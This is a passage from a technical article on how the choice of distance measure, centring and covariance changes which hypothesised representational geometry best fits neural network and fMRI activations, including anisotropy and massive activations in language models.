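The denominator is the same for every pair, so cosine distance is now approximately proportional to squared Euclidean distance. For *a* and *b* the approximation gives 4/800 = 0.0050, and the exact cosine distance is 0.0049. The Spearman scores are identical to those for Euclidean distance, and the Pearson scores match those for squared Euclidean distance to two decimals. Any difference between activations along the offset hardly affects the angle, so cosine distance then approximately follows the squared Euclidean distance in the remaining directions.

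An offset much smaller than 20 is enough to change which geometry fits best. Under cosine distance, N has a higher Pearson score than D once the third unit's constant value exceeds about 0.92, which is less than the length of the shortest vector in the original example. Activations in language models often share an offset that is large compared with the differences between states, so a researcher who chooses cosine distance to ignore length may get a result close to the Euclidean one.

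The offset also weakens the RMSNorm argument for cosine distance. With two units, RMSNorm made dim red and bright red identical. With the third unit, it turns them into (0.09, 0, 1.73) and (0.26, 0, 1.71), assuming gains of 1, and the next block can still distinguish them by their first coordinate. Whether normalisation hides brightness therefore depends on the offset, even though adding the offset does not change the differences between the states before normalisation.

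### Correlation distance depends on the axes

With the third unit included, correlation distance fits neither hypothesis well. The closest pair is dim red and bright green, which differ in both colour and brightness. Pattern centring removes one of the three dimensions, and the offset nearly removes another, because moving a pattern along the offset barely changes its angle. The remaining dimension is roughly the difference between the first two units, which is 1 for *a* and 1.10 for *d*, but 3 for *b* and 0.37 for *c*. In a layer with thousands of units, losing two dimensions would usually matter much less.

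Pattern centring removes little of an offset like this one, which differs across units. The vector (0, 0, 20) becomes (−6.67, −6.67, 13.33), which still has a length of 16.3. In a layer of 1,000 units, an offset of 20 on a single unit would still have a length of 19.99 after centring.

Rotating the coordinates changes the result for correlation distance. One rotation that turns the third axis into the direction (1, 1, 1) takes *a* = (1, 0, 20) to (12.25, 10.84, 11.55). The offset is now equal on all three coordinates, so pattern centring removes it and leaves (0.71, −0.71, 0). The same happens for the other states, leaving a rotated copy of the original two-unit example. Correlation distance now equals the original cosine distance, and D scores 1.00 and N −0.50. The scores for Euclidean and cosine distance stay the same, because both distances use only inner products and lengths, which rotations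 preserve. Correlation distance changes because pattern centring also uses the direction (1, 1, …, 1), which does not rotate with the data.

Is there anything special about that direction in a transformer? It depends on the normalisation step. LayerNorm subtracts each vector's average, so it singles out exactly this direction. With gains of 1 and no bias, the connection to correlation distance is exact:

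‖LayerNorm(*x*) − LayerNorm(*y*)‖² = 2*n* × (correlation distance between *x* and *y*)

Using LayerNorm is therefore a reason to centre patterns, but using RMSNorm is not. An RMSNorm network's gains can be folded into the weights of the next layer, as Baroni and colleagues describe for LayerNorm's gains. One can then rotate the whole residual stream and adjust all the weights that read from it or write to it without changing the function the network computes. The rotation preserves Euclidean and cosine distances but can change correlation distances, so two researchers studying these equivalent networks could report that different geometries fit best.

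Even in a network with LayerNorm, correlation distance can depend on an arbitrary choice of basis. Because the next block discards the average, an engineer could centre everything the network writes to the residual stream and replace LayerNorm with RMSNorm without changing any prediction. She could then rotate the stream freely. Cosine distance in the converted network would match correlation distance in the original, but correlation distance in the converted network might not.

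Inside a feed-forward block, by contrast, each hidden unit typically passes through its own non-linear function, so the axes have a role in the computation and the average over units at least describes overall activity. Training may still give individual axes of the residual stream unusual properties, for instance because common optimisers adjust the step size separately for each coordinate. That would be a reason to look at those coordinates, but not to subtract the average over all of them.

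### When pattern centring recovers a geometry

Neuroscientists have another reason for pattern centring, which comes from their instruments. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures small volumes called voxels, each of which pools the activity of many thousands of neurons. Nili, Walther and colleagues (2020), in *Inferring exemplar discriminability in brain representations*, subtract each pattern's average over voxels before computing Euclidean or Mahalanobis distance, to remove differences in a region's overall activation.

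A theoretical analysis published by eLife, *When do measured representational distances reflect the neural representational geometry?*, shows that the operation can do something more useful. Suppose each voxel adds up the activity of *N* neurons with random weights, drawn independently from one distribution with mean μ and variance σ². If *x* and *y* are the neurons' responses to two stimuli, the expected squared difference in one voxel is

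σ²‖*x* − *y*‖² + μ²*N*²(*x̄* − *ȳ*)²

The first term is proportional to the squared distance a researcher wants to know. The second depends only on the difference in average neural activity. It arises because voxel weights are never negative, which makes μ positive. Within a voxel, increases in some neurons largely cancel decreases in others, while an increase in all neurons adds up. If μ and σ are equal and there are 1,024 neurons, a difference in average activity adds about a thousand times as much to the squared distance as an equally long difference that leaves the average unchanged.

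Pattern centring replaces the sum of squared differences over voxels with the spread of those differences around their average. The expected spread is proportional to σ²‖*x* − *y*‖² alone, so the second term disappears and the true squared distances remain, up to a constant factor. Differences in average neural activity still affect the result, because each voxel weights the neurons differently. If all neurons become more active, some voxels rise more than others, and this variation remains after the mean is subtracted.

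The paper's simulations used 1,024 neurons and 100 stimuli, with about a quarter of the variance along the average. Raw distances between voxel patterns correlated poorly with the true distances, regardless of the number of voxels. After pattern centring, the correlation was high with as few as 50 voxels. Correlation distance did somewhat worse than squared Euclidean distance on the centred patterns, because it also divides by each pattern's standard deviation. This division is a problem when responses are weak. Two stimuli that evoke no response have a correlation distance near 1, because their patterns are only noise and therefore uncorrelated.

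The proof assumes that the weights are independent, which is probably false for real voxels. One of eLife's reviewers noted that the limited spatial resolution of fMRI makes it unlikely that a neuron's weights in different voxels are unrelated. According to the paper, if a brain area is organised at several spatial scales, averaging distorts the geometry in more complex ways that pattern centring doesn't correct.

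The simulation's results for recordings of individual neurons are more relevant to artificial networks. When it sampled neurons at random without averaging them, the raw Euclidean geometry was already accurate, and pattern centring made it slightly worse. A researcher who records a network's activations reads every unit directly, so there is no averaging to correct and this defence of pattern centring doesn't apply.

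Another reviewer cited a warning by the neuroscientist Fernando Ramírez that subtracting the mean pattern can change the relations between conditions in unexpected ways. That warning is about state centring, so it doesn't contradict the proof.

### How state centring can create mirror symmetry

Ramírez's evidence comes from studies of how the brain represents faces seen from different angles. In macaques, one brain area has neurons that respond similarly to mirror-image views, such as left and right profiles. Researchers have looked for the same property in the human fusiform face area, a region that responds strongly to faces. Revsine and colleagues, with Ramírez as the last author, count six experiments on this region. In all six, researchers reported that the region distinguishes views, and in four they also reported mirror symmetry.

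To find out why the results differ, Revsine and colleagues reanalysed fMRI recordings from eight people that Ramírez, Cichy and colleagues had used in *The Neural Code for Face Orientation in the Human Fusiform Face Area* (2014). The states were five views of a face, from one profile to the other in steps of 45 degrees. Under the viewpoint hypothesis, distance grows with the angle between two views. Under the symmetry hypothesis, mirror-image views are close together. The average Spearman scores for the fusiform face area were:

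| Activation distance | Viewpoint | Mirror symmetry |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.26 | 0.00 |
| Correlation after state centring | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| Euclidean | 0.02 | 0.19 |

The viewpoint hypothesis fitted significantly better than the symmetry hypothesis under correlation distance and significantly worse under Euclidean distance. After state centring, only the symmetry score was significantly above zero, but the two scores did not differ significantly. The evidence that the choice of distance reverses the result is therefore stronger than the evidence that state centring alone does. In early visual cortex, the viewpoint hypothesis fitted best in all three analyses.

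Revsine and colleagues attribute the symmetry to differences in response strength. Several studies had found that frontal views evoke stronger responses than profiles. A small example shows how this can create apparent symmetry. Suppose the frontal view is (3, 0) and the two profiles are vectors of length 1, 30 degrees to either side of it. The profiles are then 60 degrees apart, twice as far from each other as from the frontal view, as the viewpoint hypothesis predicts. The average of the three vectors is (1.58, 0). Subtracting it leaves the frontal view pointing forwards but makes both profiles point backwards. The profiles are now 70 degrees apart and 145 degrees from the frontal view, so they have become the closest pair. They are also the closest pair under Euclidean distance, even without centring, because their lengths are similar.

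The difference in strength could come from the photographs. In two widely used sets of face images, brightness and contrast changed with the view in a roughly symmetric way. On average, a symmetric curve accounted for 62% of the variation across views, and a steady trend from one side to the other accounted for 13%. When the researchers analysed only half of each image, the curve accounted for 19% and the trend for 66%. The half-image result is relevant to early visual areas because those in each half of the brain receive input mainly from one half of the visual field, while later areas combine both.

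The researchers tested this explanation in an eight-layer network with random connections and no built-in preference for any view. The share of connections that crossed between its two halves rose from 2% in the early layers to 50% in the last. With correlation distance, the viewpoint hypothesis fitted best in nearly every layer. With Euclidean distance, or with correlation distance after state centring, mirror symmetry appeared in the later layers. For one combination of images and filters, state centring had the opposite effect, making the viewpoint hypothesis fit better in the early layers, which contained a genuine symmetric pattern.

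These simulations show that image brightness and the choice of analysis are enough to produce the published disagreement, but not that the human brain lacks mirror-symmetric neurons. A conference summary of the reanalysis, *Resolving discrepant conclusions regarding the representation of mirror-symmetric face views* (2023), suggests that the human findings are an artefact, but the journal article calls them inconclusive and recommends experiments with balanced images. Averaging within voxels is another possible cause. *Adjudicating between face-coding models with individual-face fMRI responses* reports that a simple model built from edge-detecting filters became almost completely insensitive to mirror reversal once its simulated voxels averaged over many units.

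Part of the dispute over "mean removal" comes from conflating the two operations, but there is also a real disagreement about whether to keep differences in vector length. The eLife analysis recommends Euclidean distance after pattern centring, which retains differences in response strength. Revsine and colleagues regard those differences as a likely source of false symmetry in the face data. The formula for voxel averaging can't settle this disagreement because it doesn't explain why one stimulus evokes a stronger response than another.

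### What could justify an origin

The angle between two activations depends on the point from which it is measured. Cosine distance on raw activations measures it from the zero vector. There is some reason to do this in a transformer, because RMSNorm measures each vector's length from zero. However, zero has no special role in the linear maps that follow. If they include a bias, adding a constant vector to their input has the same effect as changing the bias, so a network can compute the same thing with many different offsets.

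State centring uses the average state as the origin, and that average depends on which states the researcher includes. If she leaves bright green out of the lamp example, the cosine distance between dim red and dim green after state centring rises from 0.13 to 0.22, although neither activation has changed. Counting one state twice would also move the origin. The average is easier to defend when the hypothesis gives it a meaning. If the twelve months lie evenly on a circle and each counts once, their average is the circle's centre, and angles around it correspond to differences in time of year.

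Some conclusions stay the same when the origin changes. In the four-room example, state centring lowers the ring's Pearson score under cosine distance from 1.00 to 0.80 and raises the corridor's from 0.32 to 0.59, but the ring still fits better.

A formal world model may also contain a state that is a natural zero, such as an empty board or a switched-off lamp. Suppose the lamp network's activation is (0, 0, 20) when the lamp is off. Subtracting this vector from the four states, instead of their average, recovers the original two-unit example, and D scores 1.00 again. The angles now describe how each state differs from darkness, which is a sensible way to study colour. The researcher would have to record the "off" activation rather than assume it, because the network might represent darkness as a separate condition, far from the point where the red and green directions meet.

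## Anisotropy and outlier dimensions in language models

Activations in language models often share an offset, like the one the constant third unit added in the lamp example. Researchers call this *anisotropy*, which means an uneven spread of activations over directions. They also use the word when most of the variance lies in a few directions. The two properties often occur together but affect comparisons between hypotheses differently.

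### Two properties called anisotropy

*How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) introduced the most common measure of anisotropy, the average cosine between the activations of randomly chosen words. Ethayarajh found that activations were anisotropic, or unevenly spread, in every contextual layer of the early language models BERT, ELMo and GPT-2.

If one draws two activations *x* and *y* independently, their average cosine depends only on the average direction:

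average of cos(*x*, *y*) = ‖average of *x*/‖*x*‖‖²

The average cosine therefore measures the common offset. It is zero when the directions cancel out, even if every activation lies on a single line. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) also reports the length of the average activation divided by the average activation length. When all activations have the same length, the average cosine is the square of this ratio, so the two numbers measure the same property.

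Measures of concentrated variance start from the covariance matrix instead. *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026) uses one called IsoScore, which is 1 when the variance is equal in all directions. A simpler one is the share of the total variance that belongs to the single coordinate with the largest variance. Four of the text encoders that Parupudi compared show how this share can differ from the average cosine:

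| Encoder | Average cosine | Variance in the top coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.996 | 41.1% |
| multilingual-E5-large | 0.707 | 0.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.466 | 3.2% |
| all-mpnet-base | 0.016 | 0.3% |

Multilingual-E5-large has a higher average cosine similarity than Mistral-7B, but its variance is far less concentrated in one coordinate. A high average cosine therefore doesn't show that a few coordinates dominate.

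The average cosine also depends on the inputs. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) reports about 0.2 for a Mistral model and 0.8 for a Pythia model, whereas Parupudi measured 0.47 and 0.58 for models from the same two families.

### A common offset can leave the order unchanged

Suppose all activations have length *r*, and a researcher adds an offset *o* that is perpendicular to all of them. The cosine distance between two activations at an angle θ becomes

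*r*²(1 − cos θ) / (*r*² + ‖*o*‖²)

Every cosine distance shrinks by the same factor, so all three comparison scores stay the same and the same hypothesis fits best. With *r* = 1 and an offset of 20, the distances shrink to 1/401 of their original size. The offset changed which hypothesis fit best in the lamp example only because the states there differed in length.

Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026), in *The Geometry of Inference in Transformer Residual Streams*, use this property in a simplified model of how an activation approaches its final state. They give all the possible final states the same length and a shared component, so which final states are closest depends only on the remaining directions, however large the shared component is.

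An experiment with speech also suggests that cosine similarity can still rank activations usefully when its average is high. Rosina Fernandez, Guillaume and Wisniewski (2025), in *Assessing the Impact of Anisotropy in Neural Representations of Speech*, searched 1,000 Spanish recordings for spoken words, using cosine similarity between activations of the speech model XLSR-53. Each word appeared in ten recordings. On average, 54.7% of the top ten results were correct, compared with 16.8% for a standard acoustic representation. Both figures come from the best setting and include the recording that the query came from, which always ranked first. The search also worked in the last layers, where the cosines were almost all the same.

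Storing cosines this close together in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in language models, can make them equal, because neighbouring bfloat16 values just below 1 are about 0.004 apart. This would happen to some of the lamp's six cosines with the constant unit, which range from 0.994 to 0.9997.

### One high-variance coordinate can determine the order

Now suppose that the lamp network's third unit is not constant. It has an activation of 10 when a reading arrives by day and −10 when it arrives by night. All the readings for *a* (dim red) and *d* (bright green) happen to arrive by day, and all those for *b* (bright red) and *c* (dim green) by night. Hypothesis T groups the states by time, into {*a*, *d*} and {*b*, *c*}. As before, D groups them by colour and N by brightness. The Pearson scores under cosine distance are:

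| Third unit | Average cosine | D | N | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | 0.91 | 1.00 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Always 20 | 0.996 | −0.27 | 0.90 | −0.63 |
| 10 by day, −10 by night | −0.29 | −0.50 | −0.50 | 1.00 |

With the day–night unit, the average cosine is negative, so Ethayarajh's measure doesn't detect the problem, even though this one unit almost completely determines which states look similar. Euclidean distance gives the same three scores. State centring doesn't help because the unit's average is already zero.

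A coordinate can dominate a comparison of distances even if it has only a small share of the total variance. A coordinate with variance σ² adds 2σ² on average to the squared Euclidean distance between two random activations, so its share of the average squared distance equals its share of the variance. But comparison scores depend on how distances vary between pairs, and the coordinate's share of that variation can be much larger. If the coordinates are independent and normally distributed, each one's contribution to the squared distance has a variance of 8σ⁴ across pairs.

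If one coordinate in a 768-coordinate layer holds 10% of the variance and the others share the rest equally, that coordinate accounts for 90% of the variation in squared distance between pairs of activations. If it holds 1% of the variance, it accounts for 7%. These figures assume independent, normally distributed coordinates. Real coordinates are neither, so the figures are only a guide. Reducing the dominant coordinate's influence preserves the order of pairs by distance only if the other coordinates happen to give the same order.

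### How much of cosine similarity comes from one coordinate

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, tested whether this happens in real language models. The cosine between *u* and *v* is a sum over coordinates, in which coordinate *i* contributes

*u*ᵢ*v*ᵢ / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖)

They averaged each coordinate's contribution to the cosine over 500,000 random pairs of Wikipedia tokens, for each layer of BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet, which all have 768 coordinates per layer. In layers 10 and 11 of XLNet, a single coordinate contributed about 99% or more of the average cosine. One coordinate in XLNet's final layer had an average activation of 180, while the others averaged −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77.

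A large contribution to the average could come from a harmless constant. Timkey and van Schijndel therefore also removed the coordinates that contributed most and recalculated every cosine. They report *r*², the share of the variation in the original cosines that the new ones explain:

| Model and layer | Average cosine | Share from the top coordinate | *r*² without the top coordinate | *r*² without the top three |
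|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 11 | 0.640 | 27.5% | 0.967 | 0.352 |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88.4% | 0.046 | 0.048 |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 0.124 | 0.150 |
| XLNet, layer 12 | 0.884 | 97.3% | 0.028 | 0.024 |

In layer 11 of BERT, cosines computed without one outlier coordinate, over the other 767, explain less than 5% of the variation in the original cosines. A researcher who used the original cosines to compare hypothesised geometries would mostly be testing them against that one coordinate.

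Switching to Euclidean distance doesn't solve the problem. Timkey and van Schijndel repeated the analysis with it in an appendix, removing the coordinates with the highest variance. For layer 11 of BERT, *r*² was 0.434 after they removed one coordinate. For layer 9 of GPT-2, it was 0.990 after one and 0.002 after three. These results must come from concentrated variance, because a common offset has no effect on Euclidean distance.

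### Massive activations and first tokens

GPT-2's drop from 0.990 to 0.002 may come from a small number of tokens. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes individual activations thousands of times larger than typical ones. An activation is counted as massive if it exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest activation was above 2,000 and the median was 0.2. At most four of the roughly 40,000 activations in a short input were massive. They always occurred in the same two coordinates, at the first token and at the first full stop or newline.

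GPT-2 has massive activations only at the first token. Timkey and van Schijndel used inputs of 128 tokens, so about 1.6% of random pairs consist of one first token and one later token. The distances for these pairs would be very large, and *r*² is sensitive to extreme values. Removing the coordinates with massive activations could therefore reduce *r*² almost to zero while changing the distance ranking of the other pairs far less.

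The pattern of the drop fits this explanation. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* reports that the affected coordinates become large together and in almost fixed proportions. If one were removed, the others would therefore still separate the same pairs. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) identifies three such coordinates in GPT-2, numbers 138, 378 and 447.

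Some outlier dimensions are large at most tokens and contain no massive activations. Sun and colleagues found 10 such dimensions in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B. Leaving out first tokens and delimiters therefore removes massive activations but not these outliers.

First tokens are also hard to compare with one another. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* reports that the cosine similarity between tokens with massive activations approaches 1, even if the tokens differed before these activations appeared. In seven Llama and Qwen models, more than 98% of the vocabulary developed massive activations when placed first. So if a researcher uses each state's name as a one-word prompt, with no start marker before it, the middle-layer activations may be almost identical for every state.

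Recent models still have massive activations. The seven models include two from the Qwen3 family, released in 2025. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) describes massive activations as present across modern model families and traces them to a single input coordinate. One feed-forward block produces them when this coordinate exceeds a certain value.

Only some changes to the architecture reduce massive activations. In *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026), models with 160 and 290 million parameters had a separate, protected channel for their predictions, but massive activations appeared in that channel too. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, which tested models with 7 billion parameters, the largest activation was 3,818 in the standard design, 520 with an extra normalisation after each block, and 202 with a version of gated attention.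 All three models predicted text about equally well. Since designs differ so much, researchers have to look for massive activations in the particular model they are studying.

### Do these coordinates matter to the network?

If a coordinate dominates the distances but has little effect on the network's predictions, the best-fitting hypothesis describes something the network hardly uses. To test for this, Timkey and van Schijndel set single coordinates to zero in the last four layers of each model and measured how much the predictions changed. In the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, the coordinates that dominated cosine similarity had very little effect. The mismatch was smaller in BERT.

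Sun and colleagues got a very different result when they set four massive activations in LLaMA2-7B to zero. The model's average accuracy on five tasks fell from 69% to 37%. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* also reports that prediction worsened in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama when the three largest coordinates were held at a fixed value in every layer, although the test used only eight sequences.

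Differences between the interventions may explain the disagreement. Sun and colleagues removed the massive activations at the layer where they first appear, so every later layer ran without them. Timkey and van Schijndel changed only late layers, setting the normalisation step's gain and bias for that coordinate to zero. In GPT-2, the next block then receives zero for that coordinate, but the coordinate still contributes to the length by which normalisation divides.

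When Sun and colleagues set the massive activations to their average values instead of zero, accuracy stayed at 69%. The model's performance depends on these activations being large, but not on their small differences from one input to another. This test is more informative than zeroing for comparing hypotheses, because distances between states depend only on differences. A coordinate can be essential to the network even when its variation across states has no effect on the predictions.

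Cosine similarity also seems to be a poor guide to the information in an activation. In *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces*, Nastase and Merlo (2025) represented each sentence in two ways, as the average of its tokens' vectors and as the vector of a special classification token. In the model Electra, the two vectors were almost perpendicular, yet simple classifiers trained on each did about equally well on tests of grammar and meaning. In RoBERTa, the two vectors were very similar, but the classifiers' performance on individual tests differed a lot between them.

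### When other measures beat cosine

Parupudi's comparison shows when concentrated variance affects results in practice. It covers cosine distance, Euclidean distance and 17 other measures of similarity, including several that limit the influence of extreme coordinates. It uses seven sets of sentence pairs: three with graded similarity ratings, two with judgements of whether the sentences are paraphrases or duplicates, and two with judgements of whether one sentence follows from the other.

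In nine encoders, the top coordinate held more than 1% of the variance. On these, the best alternative to cosine raised the Spearman correlation with people's labels by 0.055 on average, from a low 0.324. On the ten other encoders, the average gain was only 0.001. The best single alternative, which correlates the ranks of the coordinates within each vector, gained 0.053 on the first nine encoders. Manhattan distance, the sum of absolute differences, gained 0.028. Correlation distance gained nothing, since subtracting a vector's average barely reduces the effect of one extreme coordinate.

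The top coordinate's share of the variance predicted how much an encoder would gain, with a linear correlation of 0.95, or 0.91 without GPT-2, an extreme case. The average cosine was a weaker predictor, at 0.69, as expected if it mainly measures the offset. The top coordinate's share had a rank correlation of 0.86, and the broader measures came closer to it than they did on linear correlation, so it isn't clearly the best diagnostic.

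Parupudi then tested whether concentrated variance causes the problem by removing each encoder's top ten *principal components*, the perpendicular directions with the most variance. On the nine concentrated encoders, cosine's score rose from 0.324 to 0.417, and the alternatives' advantage over cosine shrank by 87%. Removing ten random directions shrank it by only 10%. On the other ten encoders, removing the top components lowered cosine's score by 0.014, because those directions contained useful information.

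Parupudi acknowledges that this does not cleanly prove causation, because removing a direction also removes everything else it encodes. The comparison with random directions rules out a general effect of having fewer dimensions, but it can't show whether the variance itself or some particular content of the top directions was responsible.

A distance that agrees better with people's judgements of sentences doesn't necessarily agree better with the network's own model of a domain. For example, a network trained on a board game might use a high-variance coordinate to represent whose turn it is. People comparing two board positions might ignore whose turn it is, but a formal world model of the game would include it.

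### What each remedy can delete

Several methods can reduce the influence of a dominant coordinate. Four of them give these Pearson scores on the lamp example with the day–night unit. All rows use Euclidean distance except the rank row, which uses a rank-based distance.

| Treatment | D | N | T |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.50 | −0.50 | 1.00 |
| Drop the third unit | −0.31 | 0.85 | −0.54 |
| Remove the top principal component | −0.30 | 0.98 | −0.67 |
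| Use ranks within each vector | −0.50 | −0.50 | 1.00 |
| Standardise each unit over the four states | −0.43 | 0.23 | 0.21 |

Whether any of these is an improvement depends on why time of day matters. If the readings for *a* and *d* came from daytime just because of how the researcher collected them, dropping the third unit correctly reveals the effect of brightness. Recording every state equally often by day and by night would be even better, because the unit's average would then be the same for all four. But if time of day is one of the variables that distinguish the states in the world model, the untreated scores correctly show that the network represents it strongly, and dropping the unit deletes the evidence for T.

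**Dropping coordinates** is the most transparent remedy because the researcher can report exactly which ones she removed. Choosing them by their variance is better than choosing them by their share of the average cosine, which can select a harmless constant coordinate. The number removed also matters. In GPT-2, removing one coordinate changed little, but removing three changed almost everything. If the researcher chooses the number after seeing the hypotheses' scores, she can end up choosing which hypothesis wins. It is safer to fix the number in advance or report the scores for every number tried.

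Removing the top principal components also works when the dominant direction doesn't line up with a coordinate, but it may remove the structure that the hypothesis describes. For example, if a network places the twelve months on a circle that accounts for most of the variance between months, the top two components span the plane of the circle, so removing them removes the circle.

In the four-room example, removing the top component makes the ring score higher than the corridor. The rooms' activations lie in a plane, and the top component holds 56% of the variance. Without it, rooms A and D have identical activations, and so do B and C. Under Euclidean distance, the corridor's score falls from 0.74 to −0.32, while the ring's stays at 0.50. But the remaining activations occupy only two distinct points on a line, so they don't form a ring.

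A small number of states makes this problem worse. After state centring, the activation vectors of *k* states span at most *k* − 1 dimensions, so removing ten components calculated from twelve months would leave at most one dimension. Calculating the components from a broad sample of text avoids this limit, but they may still overlap with the directions that distinguish the months.

**Rank-based distances** don't require the researcher to decide what to remove. One such distance is 1 minus the rank correlation that did best in Parupudi's comparison. The difference in rank on any one of *n* coordinates adds at most about 6/*n* to this distance, or 0.008 when *n* is 768. The lamp example has only three units, so the day–night unit still dominates there.

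Rank-based distances ignore the size of an activation, even though that size might encode the variable in question. They also don't remove an offset that differs across coordinates, so if the coordinates' averages are far apart compared with their variation, the ranks will be nearly the same for every state unless the researcher applies state centring first. Rotating the coordinates can change rank-based distances, as it can correlation distance, even if the network's function stays the same.

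**Standardising** means subtracting each coordinate's average and dividing by its standard deviation, so that all coordinates contribute equally to the average squared distance. Timkey and van Schijndel tested it against people's ratings of how similar two words are. It worked best of the remedies they tried, improving the match with those ratings in almost every layer, apart from early layers of BERT. Subtracting only the average also helped in most models, but not in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, because the dominant coordinates there have very high variance, which subtracting the average doesn't reduce.

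Standardised distances depend on the data used to calculate the standard deviations. If the researcher uses only the states under study, a coordinate that clearly separates them counts no more than one that differs between them only by chance. In a layer where five coordinates encode the state and hundreds contain only noise, the noise would dominate the distances. Even in the two-unit lamp example, which has no outlier, standardising lowers N's Euclidean score from 0.85 to 0.59.

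If she uses a broad sample of text instead, massive activations can distort the standard deviations. Suppose a coordinate reaches 2,500 at one token in 4,096 and elsewhere varies with a standard deviation of 0.5. Its overall standard deviation is about 39, so dividing by it shrinks the ordinary variation to 0.013, and the coordinate barely affects distances between the other tokens. Excluding first tokens and delimiters when calculating the standard deviations prevents this.

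Standardising also treats each coordinate separately. If a dominant direction involves all coordinates equally, no coordinate stands out, and dividing each by its own standard deviation leaves the direction as dominant as before. Whitening accounts for how coordinates vary together, so it can reduce the direction's dominance, but the researcher then has to choose an entire covariance matrix.

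## Mahalanobis distance and the choice of covariance

To whiten activations with a covariance matrix Σ, the researcher divides each activation's value along every principal component of Σ by the standard deviation in that direction. If the matrix *W* performs this operation, then *W*ᵀ*W* = Σ⁻¹ and

‖*Wx* − *Wy*‖² = (*x* − *y*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − *y*)

The right-hand side is the squared Mahalanobis distance, so Mahalanobis distance is Euclidean distance after whitening. A gap of size *g* along a principal component with variance *v* adds *g*²/*v* to the squared distance.

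Mahalanobis distance depends on the choice of covariance, Σ. *Noise covariance* describes how activations vary around their state's mean when the input changes but the state doesn't. *Total covariance* describes how activations vary across all states, so it includes the differences that the hypotheses are about. A paper that reports "Mahalanobis distance" without saying which covariance it used omits a choice that can change which geometry fits best.

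### Four covariances for the lamp

In the two-unit lamp example, hypothesis D groups the states by colour and hypothesis N groups them by brightness. Suppose repeated readings of the same lamp give slightly different activations. In one version, the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in the first unit and 0.25 in the second. In the other version, these values are swapped. The average activations are the same in both.

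| Covariance | Pearson score, D | Pearson score, N | Spearman score, D | Spearman score, N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity (Euclidean distance) | −0.31 | 0.85 | 0.00 | 0.85 |
| Noise, mostly in the first unit | 0.30 | −0.04 | 0.41 | 0.00 |
| Noise, mostly in the second unit | −0.48 | 0.97 | −0.41 | 0.83 |
| Total covariance of the four states | 0.03 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.22 |

The two noise covariances give opposite winners. With total covariance, the winner depends on the comparison score: N fits better by Pearson correlation and D by Spearman correlation. The squared distances in that row are 0.8 for *a*–*c*, 4.8 for *a*–*b* and *c*–*d*, and 7.2 for the other three pairs. (A program has to treat those three as tied despite rounding errors, or the Spearman scores will differ.)

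Total covariance also makes the angle between red and green irrelevant, whereas under Euclidean distance D fitted best only if that angle was above 60 degrees. An invertible linear map can turn any two colour directions that don't lie on one line into any other such pair, and re-estimating the covariance cancels the map's effect on the distances. The last row of the table would therefore be the same for an angle of 5 degrees or 90.

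For the four rooms, Mahalanobis distance with total covariance gives Pearson scores of 0.65 for the corridor and 0.52 for the ring, compared with 0.74 and 0.50 under Euclidean distance.

### Noise covariance measures how well a readout can tell states apart

Suppose the activations for each state are normally distributed around its mean, with the same noise covariance Σ for every state. The most accurate way to tell two equally likely states apart is then a linear readout, which weights the units by Σ⁻¹(*x* − *y*) and compares the weighted sum with a threshold. Its accuracy depends only on the Mahalanobis distance *d* between the means *x* and *y*. The accuracy is 69% when *d* is 1, 84% when *d* is 2, 97.7% when *d* is 4 and 99.9% when *d* is 6.

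*Decoding and geometry of ten finger movements*, a study of neural recordings, describes Mahalanobis distance as a continuous analogue of classification accuracy that doesn't saturate, because the distance can keep increasing when accuracy is already near 100%.

*Inferring brain-computational mechanisms with models of activity measurements* (Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen, 2016) extends this interpretation from single pairs to the whole matrix. If two systems have the same Euclidean distances after noise whitening, any readout that begins with a linear transformation, including some non-linear readouts, can extract the same information about the stimuli from both. The matrix therefore has a clear meaning only in terms of what such a readout could extract, and the next layer of the network may not use that readout.

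### Total covariance shrinks the differences under study

Total covariance is the sum of the average noise covariance and the covariance of the state means. The farther apart the means lie in some direction, the larger the variance by which whitening divides in that direction. For two equally frequent states with noise-based distance *d*, the distance based on total covariance satisfies

*d*ₜ² = *d*² / (1 + *d*²/4)

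A distance of 1 becomes 0.89, a distance of 10 becomes 1.96, and no distance can exceed 2. So two states that a readout would almost never confuse may look barely farther apart than two it often confuses.

With more states, the shrinkage is strongest along the directions in which the states differ most. If a hypothesis describes those directions, whitening removes much of the evidence for it. Standardising over the states under study has the same problem, because it is whitening with the correlations set to zero.

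### Why every pair can end up equally far apart

In the extreme case, whitening by total covariance removes all the evidence about which geometry fits. Suppose we calculate the total covariance from the mean activations of *n* states, and these means are *affinely independent*, meaning that none lies on the line, plane or higher-dimensional flat surface through the others. After whitening, every pair of means is √(2*n*) apart.

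1. Subtract the average state from each mean and put the results in the rows of a matrix *X*. The total covariance is *S* = *X*ᵀ*X*/*n*. If there are at least as many units as states, *S* has no inverse, because the states vary in only *n* − 1 directions. The analyst uses the pseudo-inverse *S*⁺, which inverts *S* in those directions and ignores the rest.
2. The singular value decomposition writes *X* as *ULV*ᵀ. The columns of *U* and of *V* are perpendicular vectors of length 1, and the diagonal matrix *L* contains the *n* − 1 sizes of the variation. It follows that *S*⁺ = *nVL*⁻²*V*ᵀ.
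3. The inner products between the whitened states are the entries of *XS*⁺*X*ᵀ = *nUU*ᵀ. The matrix *L* has cancelled out, and with it all information about how much the states vary in each direction.
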